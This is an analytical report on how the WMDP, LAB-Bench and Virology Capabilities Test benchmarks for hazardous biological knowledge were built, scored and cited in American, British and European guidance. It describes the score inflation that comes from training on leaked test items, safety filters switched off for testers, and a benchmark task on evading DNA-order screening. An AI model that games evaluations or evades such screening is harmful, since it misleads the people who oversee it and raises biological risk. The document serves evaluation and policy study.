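# How Nonprofit Tests of Hazardous Biological Knowledge Are Cited in Government Guidance and International Reports

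## What hazardous-knowledge tests are and how official documents use them

A hazardous-knowledge test is a fixed set of questions meant to gauge knowledge that would help someone make or use a dangerous agent, such as a virus, a toxin or a nerve gas. A tester puts the questions to an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, and records the share it answers correctly. Researchers also call such a set a benchmark because it lets people compare models' scores on the same questions.

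The discussion below covers three of these tests. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and computer security that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety made in 2024 with the company Scale AI and other partners. LAB-Bench, which the nonprofit FutureHouse made the same year, measures practical skills in biology research; FutureHouse did not design it to test weapons knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025 and made mainly by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers troubleshooting in the virology laboratory.

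Since 2023, officials in several countries have had to write about dangerous AI capabilities while the science of measuring them was still young, and they could cite question sets written outside government. It is less clear whether governments now use a handful of nonprofit tests as their standard for judging AI models or only cite them in footnotes. Answering this requires distinguishing several kinds of citation that are easily confused.

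### Why the questions stand in for something else

Governments want to know whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but they cannot test this by having someone try to build one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted in its draft guidelines for AI developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), that realistically imitating a malicious actor may be prohibitively dangerous or unethical. Even when it is neither, testers may be unable to reproduce the time, equipment and expertise that such an actor would have.

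Testers therefore measure a proxy, a safer substitute for the dangerous thing they want to know about. Some proxies resemble the danger more closely than others. In the institute's scheme, a "safe proxy" is a close one: a model helps a person synthesise a harmless biological agent with properties similar to those of a dangerous one, so the skill required is the same. Single steps of a longer task are looser proxies, followed by tasks that experts think call on similar skills, and then by tasks that are merely easier than the misuse in question. Written questions are mostly among the looser proxies. When the Center for AI Safety announced *The WMDP Benchmark*, it described the questions as covering information that correlates with hazardous knowledge, is adjacent to it or forms a component of it. The "proxy" in WMDP's name is thus looser than the institute's "safe proxy".

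Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who introduced the test in *The WMDP Benchmark*, kept 122 biosecurity questions private because they were too sensitive to publish. They gave both the private and public sets to two openly available models, before and after applying a technique meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Each model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, which is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones. The comparison does not show whether a model that can answer the questions can also help a person do laboratory work.

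The gap between a test task and the dangerous one also affects how a score can be interpreted. If the test task is much easier, failure is more informative than success, because a model that cannot answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that inexpensive early benchmarks may suggest a dangerous capability that more rigorous and realistic testing does not confirm. For many tasks, it preferred to observe a person working with the model, as in uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model's help. These studies need participants and sometimes a laboratory, so question sets tend to come first.

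### Where the demand came from

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on AI. Section 4.1 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department, 270 days to launch "an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks" for evaluating AI capabilities, with a focus on those that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The order listed this task under guidelines and best practices intended to promote "consensus industry standards", so the White House saw benchmarks from the start as something that might become standards.

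Other parts of the order created a need for tests without supplying any. Section 4.2 required reports from companies developing the largest models, at first those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Until NIST produced guidance, a company's report had to include the results of any adversarial testing it had done on whether its model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors. The section did not name a test or set a score. The order also required the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating biological, chemical and nuclear threats. The department had to use "existing solutions where possible" and consult civil society and third-party evaluators. These provisions gave outside groups with usable tests good reason to expect government interest.

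WMDP appeared in March 2024, a little over four months later. In the version published at a machine-learning conference that July, Li and colleagues opened with the executive order, then objected that the evaluations being built by governments and leading companies were private and covered a narrow range of scenarios, which held back research by anyone else. The Center for AI Safety went further, claiming that governments, industry and researchers had all lacked a high-quality dataset for the purpose, and hoped that WMDP would inform policymakers. These claims come from the test's builders, and builders tend to describe the need for their product as large. But the point about privacy is hard to dispute, since outside researchers cannot study or criticise a test they cannot see.

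The order prompted WMDP but did not commission it. NIST itself produced mostly guidance. In its account of how it carried out the order, NIST listed a first draft of the misuse guidelines as its response to the benchmark task and two related tasks. It released that draft on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order was issued.

### The bodies that cite the tests, and the dates

NIST writes voluntary technical guidance for companies. In 2025, the US government renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute (US AISI) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its British counterpart, UK AISI, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute the same year. UK AISI's staff test models themselves.

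UK AISI also hosted the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in which 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the scientific literature on advanced AI. An advisory panel represented 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The report makes no policy recommendations. It has an official mandate, but its content is independent, so it does not bind the British government or any other.

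The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It is the only one of these bodies backed by a statute that requires developers to evaluate their models. The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign as a way to meet their duties under the Act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
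| November 2023 | At the Bletchley summit in Britain, 30 nations agree to develop an international scientific report on AI risk |
| March 2024 | The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and partners release WMDP |
| May 2024 | The experts under Bengio publish an interim report |
| 26 July 2024 | NIST releases the first draft of its misuse guidelines |
| During 2024 | FutureHouse releases LAB-Bench |
| 15 January 2025 | US AISI releases the second draft |
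| 20 January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 |
| 29 January 2025 | The first full International AI Safety Report appears |
| During 2025 | SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and partners release the VCT; the American and British institutes take their new names |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission releases the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models take effect |
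| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 1 August 2026 | Deadline under that order for a classified benchmarking process |

The second American draft was much fuller than the first. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the notice that accompanied it, lists new appendices on evaluation methods and on chemical and biological misuse, and reports that more than 70 experts commented on the earlier draft. The order behind the work was revoked five days later, though the comment period ran until March.

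The White House asked for benchmarks again in its June 2026 order, this time for cyber capabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies are to develop a classified process for deciding, based on a model's cyber capabilities, whether it falls under a voluntary scheme of review before release. In the 2023 order, the White House had named biosecurity and worked through a civilian standards agency, but a public set of biology questions has no obvious place in the 2026 process.

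### Six levels of official use

A claim that "the government uses WMDP" can refer to anything from a footnote to a legal duty. The table lists six uses, what each commits the official body to, and what each requires a developer to do.

| Level | What happens | What the official body commits itself to | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | An official text names the test and rests nothing on it | That the test exists | Nothing |
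| Example of a method | An official text names the test to illustrate a kind of evaluation | That this kind of evaluation is worth considering | Nothing; the developer may run the test or a comparable one |
| Evidence for a claim | An official text rests a statement about AI on scores from the test | That the scores support the statement | Nothing directly, though policy may follow from the statement |
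| Instrument | A government body runs the test itself | That the test is worth running and the results worth having | Give access to the model, if it is not public and an agreement or law provides for access |
| General criterion | An official text calls for evaluations of a certain quality, such as "state-of-the-art benchmarks", and names no test | Judging whether a developer's choice meets that quality | Choose a test, run it and be ready to defend the choice |
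| Named requirement | A binding text names the test and demands its use or a particular score | The test's content, version and upkeep | Run that test and report the result, or meet the score |

The rows of the table differ in how far officials vouch for a test and how much they require of developers, and these do not rise together. Officials who cite a score as evidence vouch for the test to a considerable degree but require nothing of any developer. A general criterion may place a real burden on a developer even though no official has vouched for any test. The evidence and instrument rows are mainly the ones that show how much trust a government places in WMDP, while the last two rows matter most to a company's compliance department.

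A test cited as an example in American guidance is not necessarily endorsed by the government. The U.S. AI Safety Institute described the practices in its draft as non-exhaustive examples, which organisations could apply as they saw fit. A disclaimer near the front adds that naming any product or material "does not imply recommendation or endorsement" by NIST, or that it is the best available. A company that advertised its score on a "NIST-recommended" test because the draft named that test would be contradicting the disclaimer.

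Inspect Evals' *WMDP* page, part of a software collection in a UK government code repository, provides a packaged version of the test that anyone can install and run. This makes WMDP easy for British officials to use, but it does not show that they have run it on any model, let alone relied on the result. Showing that they had used it would require a published run, or at least a statement that one took place. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service describes agreements under which NIST could receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release, but such access leaves open which tests the evaluators choose.

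The European Code contains the clearest example of a general criterion. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the Code's safety chapter as requiring state-of-the-art evaluations for each major risk, including chemical and biological threats, through methods such as benchmarks, adversarial testing and uplift studies. Under that wording, a developer could meet the criterion without using WMDP. A test could also cease to be state of the art, even if the Code did not change, once it reached saturation, the point at which leading models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them.

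A requirement that named a specific test could work like the computing threshold in Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report if their model exceeded a set number of operations. For example, a score above some level on the VCT could trigger a duty to add safeguards. But a test score is harder to define than a count of operations. WMDP had 4,157 questions when the Center for AI Safety announced it and 3,668 by the time of the conference paper, so a law would have to specify the version. It would also have to specify how testers put the questions, because language models are sensitive to wording. Li and colleagues used common software to standardise their prompts for this reason. Officials would have to set these details and revise them as they became outdated, which may be one reason for them to prefer the general criterion.

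### Two hard cases

A test cited only in an endnote can count as evidence, an example or a mention, depending on the sentence the note is attached to. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft has more than one kind of note. One cites a research survey as support for the statement that performance on one task may not be reliable evidence of performance on another, so the survey counts as evidence. Another offers an incident monitor run by the OECD as "one example" of a reporting format. A practical way to classify a note is to delete it and see what the main text loses. The citation is evidence if an assertion about AI loses its support, an example if a recommendation loses its illustration, and a mention if the text loses nothing, as with a work in a string of further reading. On this approach, being in an endnote does not change how a test is classified, although it does suggest that the drafters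 did not want the name in front of every reader.

The other hard case involves a system card, the document in which a company describes the testing of a new model. Suppose a company runs the VCT and reports the score in its card, and an official report then cites the card. Whether the report has also cited the test depends on what it says. If it names the VCT and bases a claim about AI and virology on the score, the level is evidence, with the qualification that the company chose the test, ran it and decided what to publish. If it says only that the company tightened its safeguards as a precaution, the report has not cited the test, however large a part the test played in the company's decision. The same applies to lists of references. The American draft's endnotes include OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 and an addendum to an Anthropic model card, but this does not mean that NIST has cited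 every test those companies describe in them.

It is sensible to record the level and the route separately. The level depends on the official wording, and the route is either direct or through a company. The route matters because it affects independence. Five official reports that cite five system cards reflect a habit shared by a few companies, though they may look like broad agreement among governments about a test.

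### From de facto standard to formal reference point

Such a habit can amount to a de facto standard, a practice that most of a field follows although no authorised body adopted it. A hazardous-knowledge test would qualify if most leading developers regularly reported results on it for new releases without being required to, which can be checked in what they publish. Official citations may encourage this reporting, but a test could become a de facto standard without them.

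A test is a formal reference point if an official text names it and attaches a consequence to a score or to the lack of one, so that somebody must do something or may no longer do it. A test named in a requirement meets this definition. A test can also meet it if the government body has announced in advance what it will do at a given score. Mentions, examples and uses as evidence do not count, however many there are. The test does not need to be reviewed by a standards body, which would use an open and balanced procedure with a right of appeal to produce a "voluntary consensus standard". A legislature could therefore make a test a formal reference point quickly and without such review, which is roughly what critics of the current practice worry about.

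Evidence that a de facto standard had become a formal reference point would include wide voluntary use, followed by an official text that names an identifiable version of the test and attaches a consequence to the result. The case would be stronger if the drafters gave existing practice as their reason for choosing that test, or if developers who preferred a different test now had to justify leaving out the usual one.

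A test could also acquire legal weight without being named in any text, through the general criterion that evaluations be state of the art. An official applying that criterion will naturally look at what the leading companies do. If they all report the same test, the official may begin to see its absence from a rival's file as a defect. The evidence would then be in the regulator's conduct, such as a request from the EU AI Office that a company explain why it had not run a particular test. Outsiders may have trouble seeing such a request. As CSET points out, signatories to the Code need to publish only summaries of their safety documents, and only under limited conditions. A lack of public evidence is therefore only a weak sign that no test has acquired legal weight this way. It is a much stronger sign that no test is required by name, because such a requirement would have to appear in a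 published text.

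## How WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test were built

Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio worked on both WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, while FutureHouse built LAB-Bench separately to track progress in automating science. The tests also differ in what they ask, how their builders compared models with people, and how much of their content is public. An official who writes only that a model did well on "a biology benchmark" leaves out most of this information.

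### WMDP

Li and colleagues, more than 50 researchers at universities, nonprofits and companies, say WMDP cost over $200,000 to develop. In their acknowledgements, they list outside support for three of the researchers but no funder for writing the questions.

Work on WMDP began with threat models, which are accounts of the steps an attacker would have to take. In biology, these steps ranged from planning an attack to designing, building, testing and releasing an agent. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions about knowledge an attacker might need, such as the history of biological weapons, published research on enhanced pathogens and laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses. The coverage is deliberately uneven. For instance, Li and colleagues added no questions about releasing pandemic agents beyond the historical ones, because they considered the information too sensitive.

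Each question has four possible answers, so guessing yields about 25%. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. In a separate screening for danger, subject experts flagged anything they considered sensitive and the team removed it. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged each question. Outside lawyers helped the team assess whether publication would comply with US export controls, which cover some technical information as well as goods.

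The first release of WMDP, somewhat longer than the conference version, contained 1,520 questions on biology, 412 on chemistry and 2,225 on computer security. An overall score would mostly reflect computer security, which made up more than half of the questions, while biology made up a little over a third. The biology score alone is therefore the right one to cite in a discussion of biological weapons.

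Li and colleagues also meant WMDP to serve research on unlearning, the technique for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. Their own method cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small openly available model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, not far above guessing. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points, although the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. The use in unlearning research explains much of WMDP's design, because people developing a removal method need a test they can run automatically and as often as they like. Public multiple-choice questions suit that better than interviews or laboratory trials.

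Li and colleagues treated a low score as stronger evidence than a high one, because a model that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. They also warned that models may have memorised some of the biology answers, since many questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the training data. A high score also does not show that a model would reveal its knowledge to a user in a helpful form, because a multiple-choice test only requires it to select an answer.

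Even so, the WMDP paper expresses hope that the benchmark will inform NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. It also suggests that a score above some threshold could flag a model for closer testing, for example by biosecurity experts. If an official text had adopted this suggestion, WMDP would have become a formal reference point in the sense defined earlier, though a high score would only have led to more testing.

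In 2024 GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 81.6% on WMDP's biology questions, 59.7% on chemistry and 51.8% on computer security. Li and colleagues compared models with one another and with random guessing, but not with people. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025), co-written by Dan Hendrycks, one of the WMDP paper's two senior authors, later gave an expert baseline of 60% and a score of around 87% for o1, a newer OpenAI model. If the baseline refers to the biology questions, as the context suggests, then even Zephyr-7B was ahead of the experts when the test came out. This is probably because multiple-choice recall suits language models, whose training data include more papers than any expert can remember, and not because Zephyr-7B was better at biology.

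### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse wants to automate scientific research and built LAB-Bench to measure progress towards that. The test has 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, according to FutureHouse's announcement, *LAB-Bench*. Open Philanthropy paid for FutureHouse's evaluation work, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt supported its research. FutureHouse developed the questions in-house, through a process it expected to reuse for harder tests. LAB-Bench tests ordinary research work, so it is unsurprising that the announcement describes no screening for danger like WMDP's.

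The software collection mentioned earlier includes a version of the public part. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* page lists these question counts:

| Task | What a model has to do | Public questions |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | Find and reason about information in research papers | 199 |
| SuppQA | Find information in the supplements to papers | 82 |
| FigQA | Interpret scientific figures | 181 |
| TableQA | Interpret tables | 244 |
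| DbQA | Retrieve information from biological databases | 520 |
| ProtocolQA | Reason about laboratory protocols | 108 |
| SeqQA | Work with DNA and protein sequences | 600 |
| Cloning Scenarios | Solve multi-step problems in molecular cloning | 33 |

Several of these tasks require skills that would help someone trying to make a weapon, and companies have used the test to assess that risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists parts of LAB-Bench among the three publicly described tests that appear most often in companies' biorisk evaluations.

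LAB-Bench lets a model answer that it has insufficient information, so the test produces more than one score. Suppose a model chooses this option on 40 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. Its accuracy is 45% (45 of all 100 questions), its precision is 75% (45 of the 60 it attempted), and its coverage is 60% (the share it attempted). A citation that gives only "the LAB-Bench score" could mean accuracy or precision, and it doesn't identify which of the eight tasks the score came from.

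In 2024 people did better than every model FutureHouse tested on nearly every task. The exception was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which narrowly beat people on TableQA, but only in precision. However, FutureHouse let its human participants use any tools except AI chatbots and gave the models none, which mattered most for questions about databases and sequences. FutureHouse expected models with suitable tools to do much better on those questions and perhaps to overtake people on some tasks. By April 2025, AI Frontiers was reporting that OpenAI's o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, against an expert average of 79%.

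The human baseline is weakest for the Cloning Scenarios. FutureHouse expected each one to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes, and its human evaluators often did not find them worth the time. It acknowledged that the baseline may be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists. A model that beats this baseline may only have outscored people who skipped the hard questions. FutureHouse also found that some models scored above chance without being able to work out any of the answers. They declined the hard problems and eliminated unlikely answers to the easier ones.

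FutureHouse considered human-level scores on all the LAB-Bench tasks necessary but not sufficient for a useful scientific assistant. It thought high accuracy on the Cloning Scenarios was probably sufficient for a model to be useful to human molecular biologists. Both claims are about helping scientists, so an official who cites LAB-Bench as a measure of biological danger also has to argue that what helps a scientist would help an attacker, and say by how much.

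### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test addresses a gap in WMDP by testing the ability to work out why a procedure has failed, which is different from knowing its theory. Many of its 322 questions combine text with an image, such as a microscope photograph. Virologists with doctoral-level training wrote and validated the questions. According to AI Frontiers, 57 expert virologists helped to develop the test, often starting from niche problems in their own experiments. The Center for AI Safety described the questions as "Google-proof", meaning that they require tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and cannot easily find by searching the web.

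According to SecureBio, the Virology Capabilities Test covers virology methods with dual-use potential, meaning that they are useful in legitimate research but also open to misuse. To limit the danger, it excludes overtly hazardous material. It also excludes general molecular biology, so a high score should reflect something more specific than broad laboratory competence.

The AI industry, whose models the test measures, partly funded its development. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by large AI companies, states in its *Latest from the FMF* update that it supported the work through the AI Safety Fund. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), an account of SecureBio's work by two of its directors, mentions other income from a multi-year philanthropic grant, licences sold to several AI companies, and contracts with the American institute CAISI and the EU AI Office.

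In its statement of principles, SecureBio promises never to accept funding that depends on its results and to keep control over its methods. Some companies pay it to cover the cost of assessing their models, and it discloses this in its public reports. These rules are sensible, but SecureBio set them itself, based on a standard written by an evaluators' association to which it belongs.

The Virology Capabilities Test has a more demanding format than WMDP. SecureBio uses what it calls multiple-response questions, which give credit only if a model selects every correct answer and no incorrect ones. If a question has five statements and at least one is correct, there are 31 possible selections, so random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. A score of 40% in this format is therefore a much stronger result than 40% on WMDP.

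Even people close to the test have described what a score shows in different ways. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and his co-author called it a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability. They also claimed that publicly available models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude", but conceded that no freely available model could yet create and release a virus for a user without expertise. The following year, Mueller and Donoughe were more cautious, calling it an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk. They made this uncertainty a focus of SecureBio's work for 2026.

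### How the 94% figure is calculated

SecureBio's best-known result from 2025 combines three numbers, each with a different basis. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1%, that o3 scored 43.8%, and that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists.

The 22.1% is an average of the experts' scores. SecureBio asked virologists to declare their areas of expertise and gave each a set of questions from those areas. They could use the internet and, according to AI Frontiers, had not helped write or review the questions they received. The 43.8% is o3's accuracy on the whole test. Because the two scores come from different sets of questions, dividing one by the other doesn't show that o3 is twice as good as an expert.

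The 94% avoids that problem by comparing o3 with one virologist at a time. SecureBio takes the questions that a particular virologist answered, works out the score of the virologist and of the model on those same questions, and notes which is higher. It repeats this for every virologist and counts:

share outperformed = (virologists who scored below the model on their own question set) ÷ (all virologists tested)

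An invented example with five virologists shows how this works. Each has answered 20 questions in their own field.

| Virologist | Virologist's score | Model's score on the same questions | Model ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 45% | Yes |
| B | 25% | 40% | Yes |
| C | 10% | 50% | Yes |
| D | 45% | 35% | No |
| E | 20% | 25% | Yes |

The model scores higher than four of the five virologists, so it outperforms 80% of them. The virologists average 23%. No one in this example scored 80%, and likewise the 94% does not mean that o3 answered 94% of any set of questions correctly.

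The size of the lead does not affect the calculation. In the example, the model beats C by eight questions and E by one, but each win counts once. If the model answered three more of D's questions correctly, the figure would rise from 80% to 100%. Matching the questions to each person's field favours the virologists, who would presumably do worse on the whole test, and this makes o3's result more impressive.

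The comparison also depends on who took part and how many questions they answered. The 94% refers to the virologists in SecureBio's sample, and applying it to virologists in general assumes that the sample is typical. Small question sets are another weakness. On a later SecureBio test, for instance, a model beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions in their own field and may have been either exceptionally good or lucky.

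Sources close to the test differ slightly on the figure. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety both give 94%, whereas AI Frontiers places o3 in the 95th percentile without explaining the difference. A report that cites the number should take it from SecureBio, which ran the comparison.

### Which questions anyone can download

It would be wrong to describe all three tests as open.

| Test | Open to anyone | Held back | Who can obtain the rest |
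|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | All the questions in the published test | 122 sensitive biology questions, and the collection of biology papers for unlearning | Researchers can request the papers; the 122 questions are private |
| LAB-Bench | 1,967 questions, or about 80% | About 490 questions | FutureHouse keeps them for its own checks |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Published examples | The dataset as a whole | Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biology |

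WMDP is the most open of the three, though some restrictions apply to related material. Applicants for the biology papers list their affiliations and collaborators on a request form, CAIS and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, and must agree not to pass the collection on.

A company may train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises the model's score without any gain in skill. FutureHouse kept a fifth of LAB-Bench private so that it could look for this by comparing a model's results on the public and private questions. LAB-Bench can fairly be called "open" in a loose sense, though outsiders cannot make this comparison.

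Access to the Virology Capabilities Test is restricted. The access terms in the table come from the Frontier Model Forum. Regulators are among those who may have the dataset, which matters for official use. SecureBio adds canary strings to its tests, which are distinctive pieces of text that help it detect whether questions have leaked. It also keeps a separate set of questions that it shares with nobody, and it forbids companies to train on any part of its tests. When it runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary scores, so the developer cannot see which questions to work on.

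Critics can download WMDP to look for bad questions, but people assembling training data can download it too. Critics of the virology test need approval to see it, which protects the questions but limits how many people can find mistakes in them. The virology test partly returned to the private evaluation that Li and colleagues had criticised, although the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio were involved in both tests. They may have been right to restrict a test of practical virology more tightly, but members of the public who read about its results in an official report cannot check the questions.

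### Scores in 2026 and SecureBio's newer tests

The scores from 2024 and 2025 are now out of date, and by the spring of 2025 results had already changed considerably from those FutureHouse described. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each of eight biology benchmarks ten times. These included WMDP's biology questions, parts of LAB-Bench and the text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. On the virology questions, the best score rose more than fourfold over the period, and o3 did about twice as well as the experts.

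The virology test has the clearest record since then, because SecureBio assesses some new models before their release. SecureBio had access to two preliminary versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and published results for the later one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers GPT-5.5's successor, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organisations on 26 June 2026. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for both assessments so that the testers could see more of what the models could do.

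| Model | Date of result | Score on the virology test | Experts outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | April 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | June 2026 | About 54% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed 100% of the experts before GPT-5.5 did. That percentage can go no higher, but the raw score can, so the raw score is now more useful for telling leading models apart. An official text that reports only the percentage of experts outperformed will show no further change, however much models improve.

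WMDP and LAB-Bench have become less informative. By April 2025, o1 had scored around 87% on WMDP, leaving little room to distinguish later models, and SecureBio included neither test in its published results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Edison Scientific, which counts LAB-Bench among its earlier work, announced a successor in *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026). The new version is considerably harder and adds tasks on patents and clinical trials.

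*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, analysed individual questions as well as whole tests. It used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty together with each test-taker's ability. It found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between leading models, but a set of difficult ones still does. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that in theory bear on real-world risks, so a test with many uninformative questions may still contain some worth running.

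SecureBio has meanwhile built further tests, some of which require a model to carry out work instead of answering questions:

| Test | What it measures | A 2026 result from SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | GPT-5.6 Sol: 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical knowledge about selected pathogens of high concern | GPT-5.5, pre-release version: 64.7% |
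| World Class Bio | Rare specialist knowledge, in 96 questions with free-form answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% |
| ABC-Bench | Designing DNA fragments, evading checks on DNA orders, and programming a laboratory robot | GPT-5.5, pre-release version: above the median expert |
| ABLE | Planning and carrying out a protein design project with specialised AI tools | GPT-5.6 Sol: best results so far on the tasks it did not refuse |
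| ReproBAIT | Rebuilding a published biological AI tool from its scientific paper | GPT-5.6 Sol: recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average |
| BioTIER | Refusing dangerous requests while answering harmless ones | GPT-5.6 Sol: refused 66% of high-risk requests and answered 99% of safe ones |

BioTIER measures a model's safeguards, and the other six measure its abilities, but each can affect results for the other. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, refused more than 90% of the pathogen test and over half of the molecular biology test, but it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. SecureBio therefore reports a corrected score that excludes refusals. This helps show what a model knows, but the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full set, so rankings based on them are less reliable.

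ABC-Bench comes closer to practical work than a set of questions can. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared models with biologists who had doctorates and some experience of both molecular biology and coding. Leading models consistently matched or outperformed them on tasks built around well-documented procedures. SecureBio's own scientists worked with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. They found that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

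A score also applies to one particular version of a model. The GPT-5.5 version that SecureBio tested in April scored 53.2% on World Class Bio. Two months later, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score near 59% for GPT-5.5. The model may have changed between the two reports, or SecureBio may have run it differently. Anyone citing such a score should give the model version and the date.

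In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended an $18,550 grant for a public record of these scores, according to Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* (2025). The resulting dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years, and SecureBio updates it as new models appear. The scores are public, but Mueller and Donoughe describe World Class Bio, the molecular biology test and the pathogen test as non-public, so few outsiders could inspect the evidence behind an official report that cited them.

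## Tests named as examples in United States guidance

NIST's misuse guidelines (NIST AI 800-1) exist in two drafts. Two of the three tests appear in them, each only in the endnotes of one draft.

| Test | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Endnote 23, on cheap tests that may show a model lacks dangerous capabilities | Absent |
| LAB-Bench | Absent | Endnote 55, on question-and-answer testing, and endnote 71, on writing answer options |
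| Virology Capabilities Test | Absent | Absent |

The Virology Capabilities Test came out after both drafts, so neither could have cited it. LAB-Bench appeared in the same month as the first draft, which probably explains why the drafters cited it only in the second. The institute cited WMDP in the first draft but not in the second, which is harder to explain.

### WMDP in the first draft

In July 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute cited the WMDP paper in advice about the cost of testing. It said that if the most accurate measurement of a capability would be expensive, a developer could start with cheaper tests, such as automated evaluations on tasks easier than the dangerous one. A poor score might indicate that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. If the result was inconclusive or worrying, the developer should move on to more expensive and precise tests. The endnote on cheaper tests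 lists three works: the WMDP paper, a set of hacking challenges from New York University, and a framework from the University of California, Berkeley, for combining early benchmarks with later adversarial testing.

This is an example on the six-level scale, because without the note the advice would lose only its illustrations. The two-stage procedure is also close to what WMDP's builders intended, though the institute did not set a score at which the second stage should begin.

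In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute shortened the advice and removed the note. It moved the hacking challenges to a new appendix on cybersecurity and dropped WMDP and the Berkeley framework from the document. The drafters could have cited WMDP where they listed unlearning as a possible safeguard, but they cited other research there.

The institute gave no reason for the change. The drafters may have lost faith in simple question sets, as a warning in their new biological appendix suggests. They may also have dropped the reference by accident while rewriting the passage. The endnotes show signs of hasty editing, such as a credit to "Terwilliger T. et al." in the first draft that became "T. et al." in the second. The removal is therefore not clear evidence that the institute judged WMDP to be a poor test. However, anyone who cites NIST AI 800-1 as official support for WMDP has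 to cite the superseded version.

### LAB-Bench in the second draft

Appendix C of the second draft categorizes methods for measuring misuse risk. The simplest is a question-and-answer environment, in which a tester gives the model fixed prompts and scores its responses. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of running a model on "MMLU, GPQA, and other widely used, public benchmarks". MMLU tests general and professional knowledge across many subjects, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. The endnote cites the papers for both tests and the LAB-Bench paper.

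LAB-Bench is therefore cited as an example of a format. The sentence it supports is not about biology or weapons, and neither MMLU nor GPQA is a test of hazardous knowledge. That sentence does not show that LAB-Bench is the government's preferred measure of biological danger, though a reader who found a biology test in the endnotes of a document on misuse risk could easily think so.

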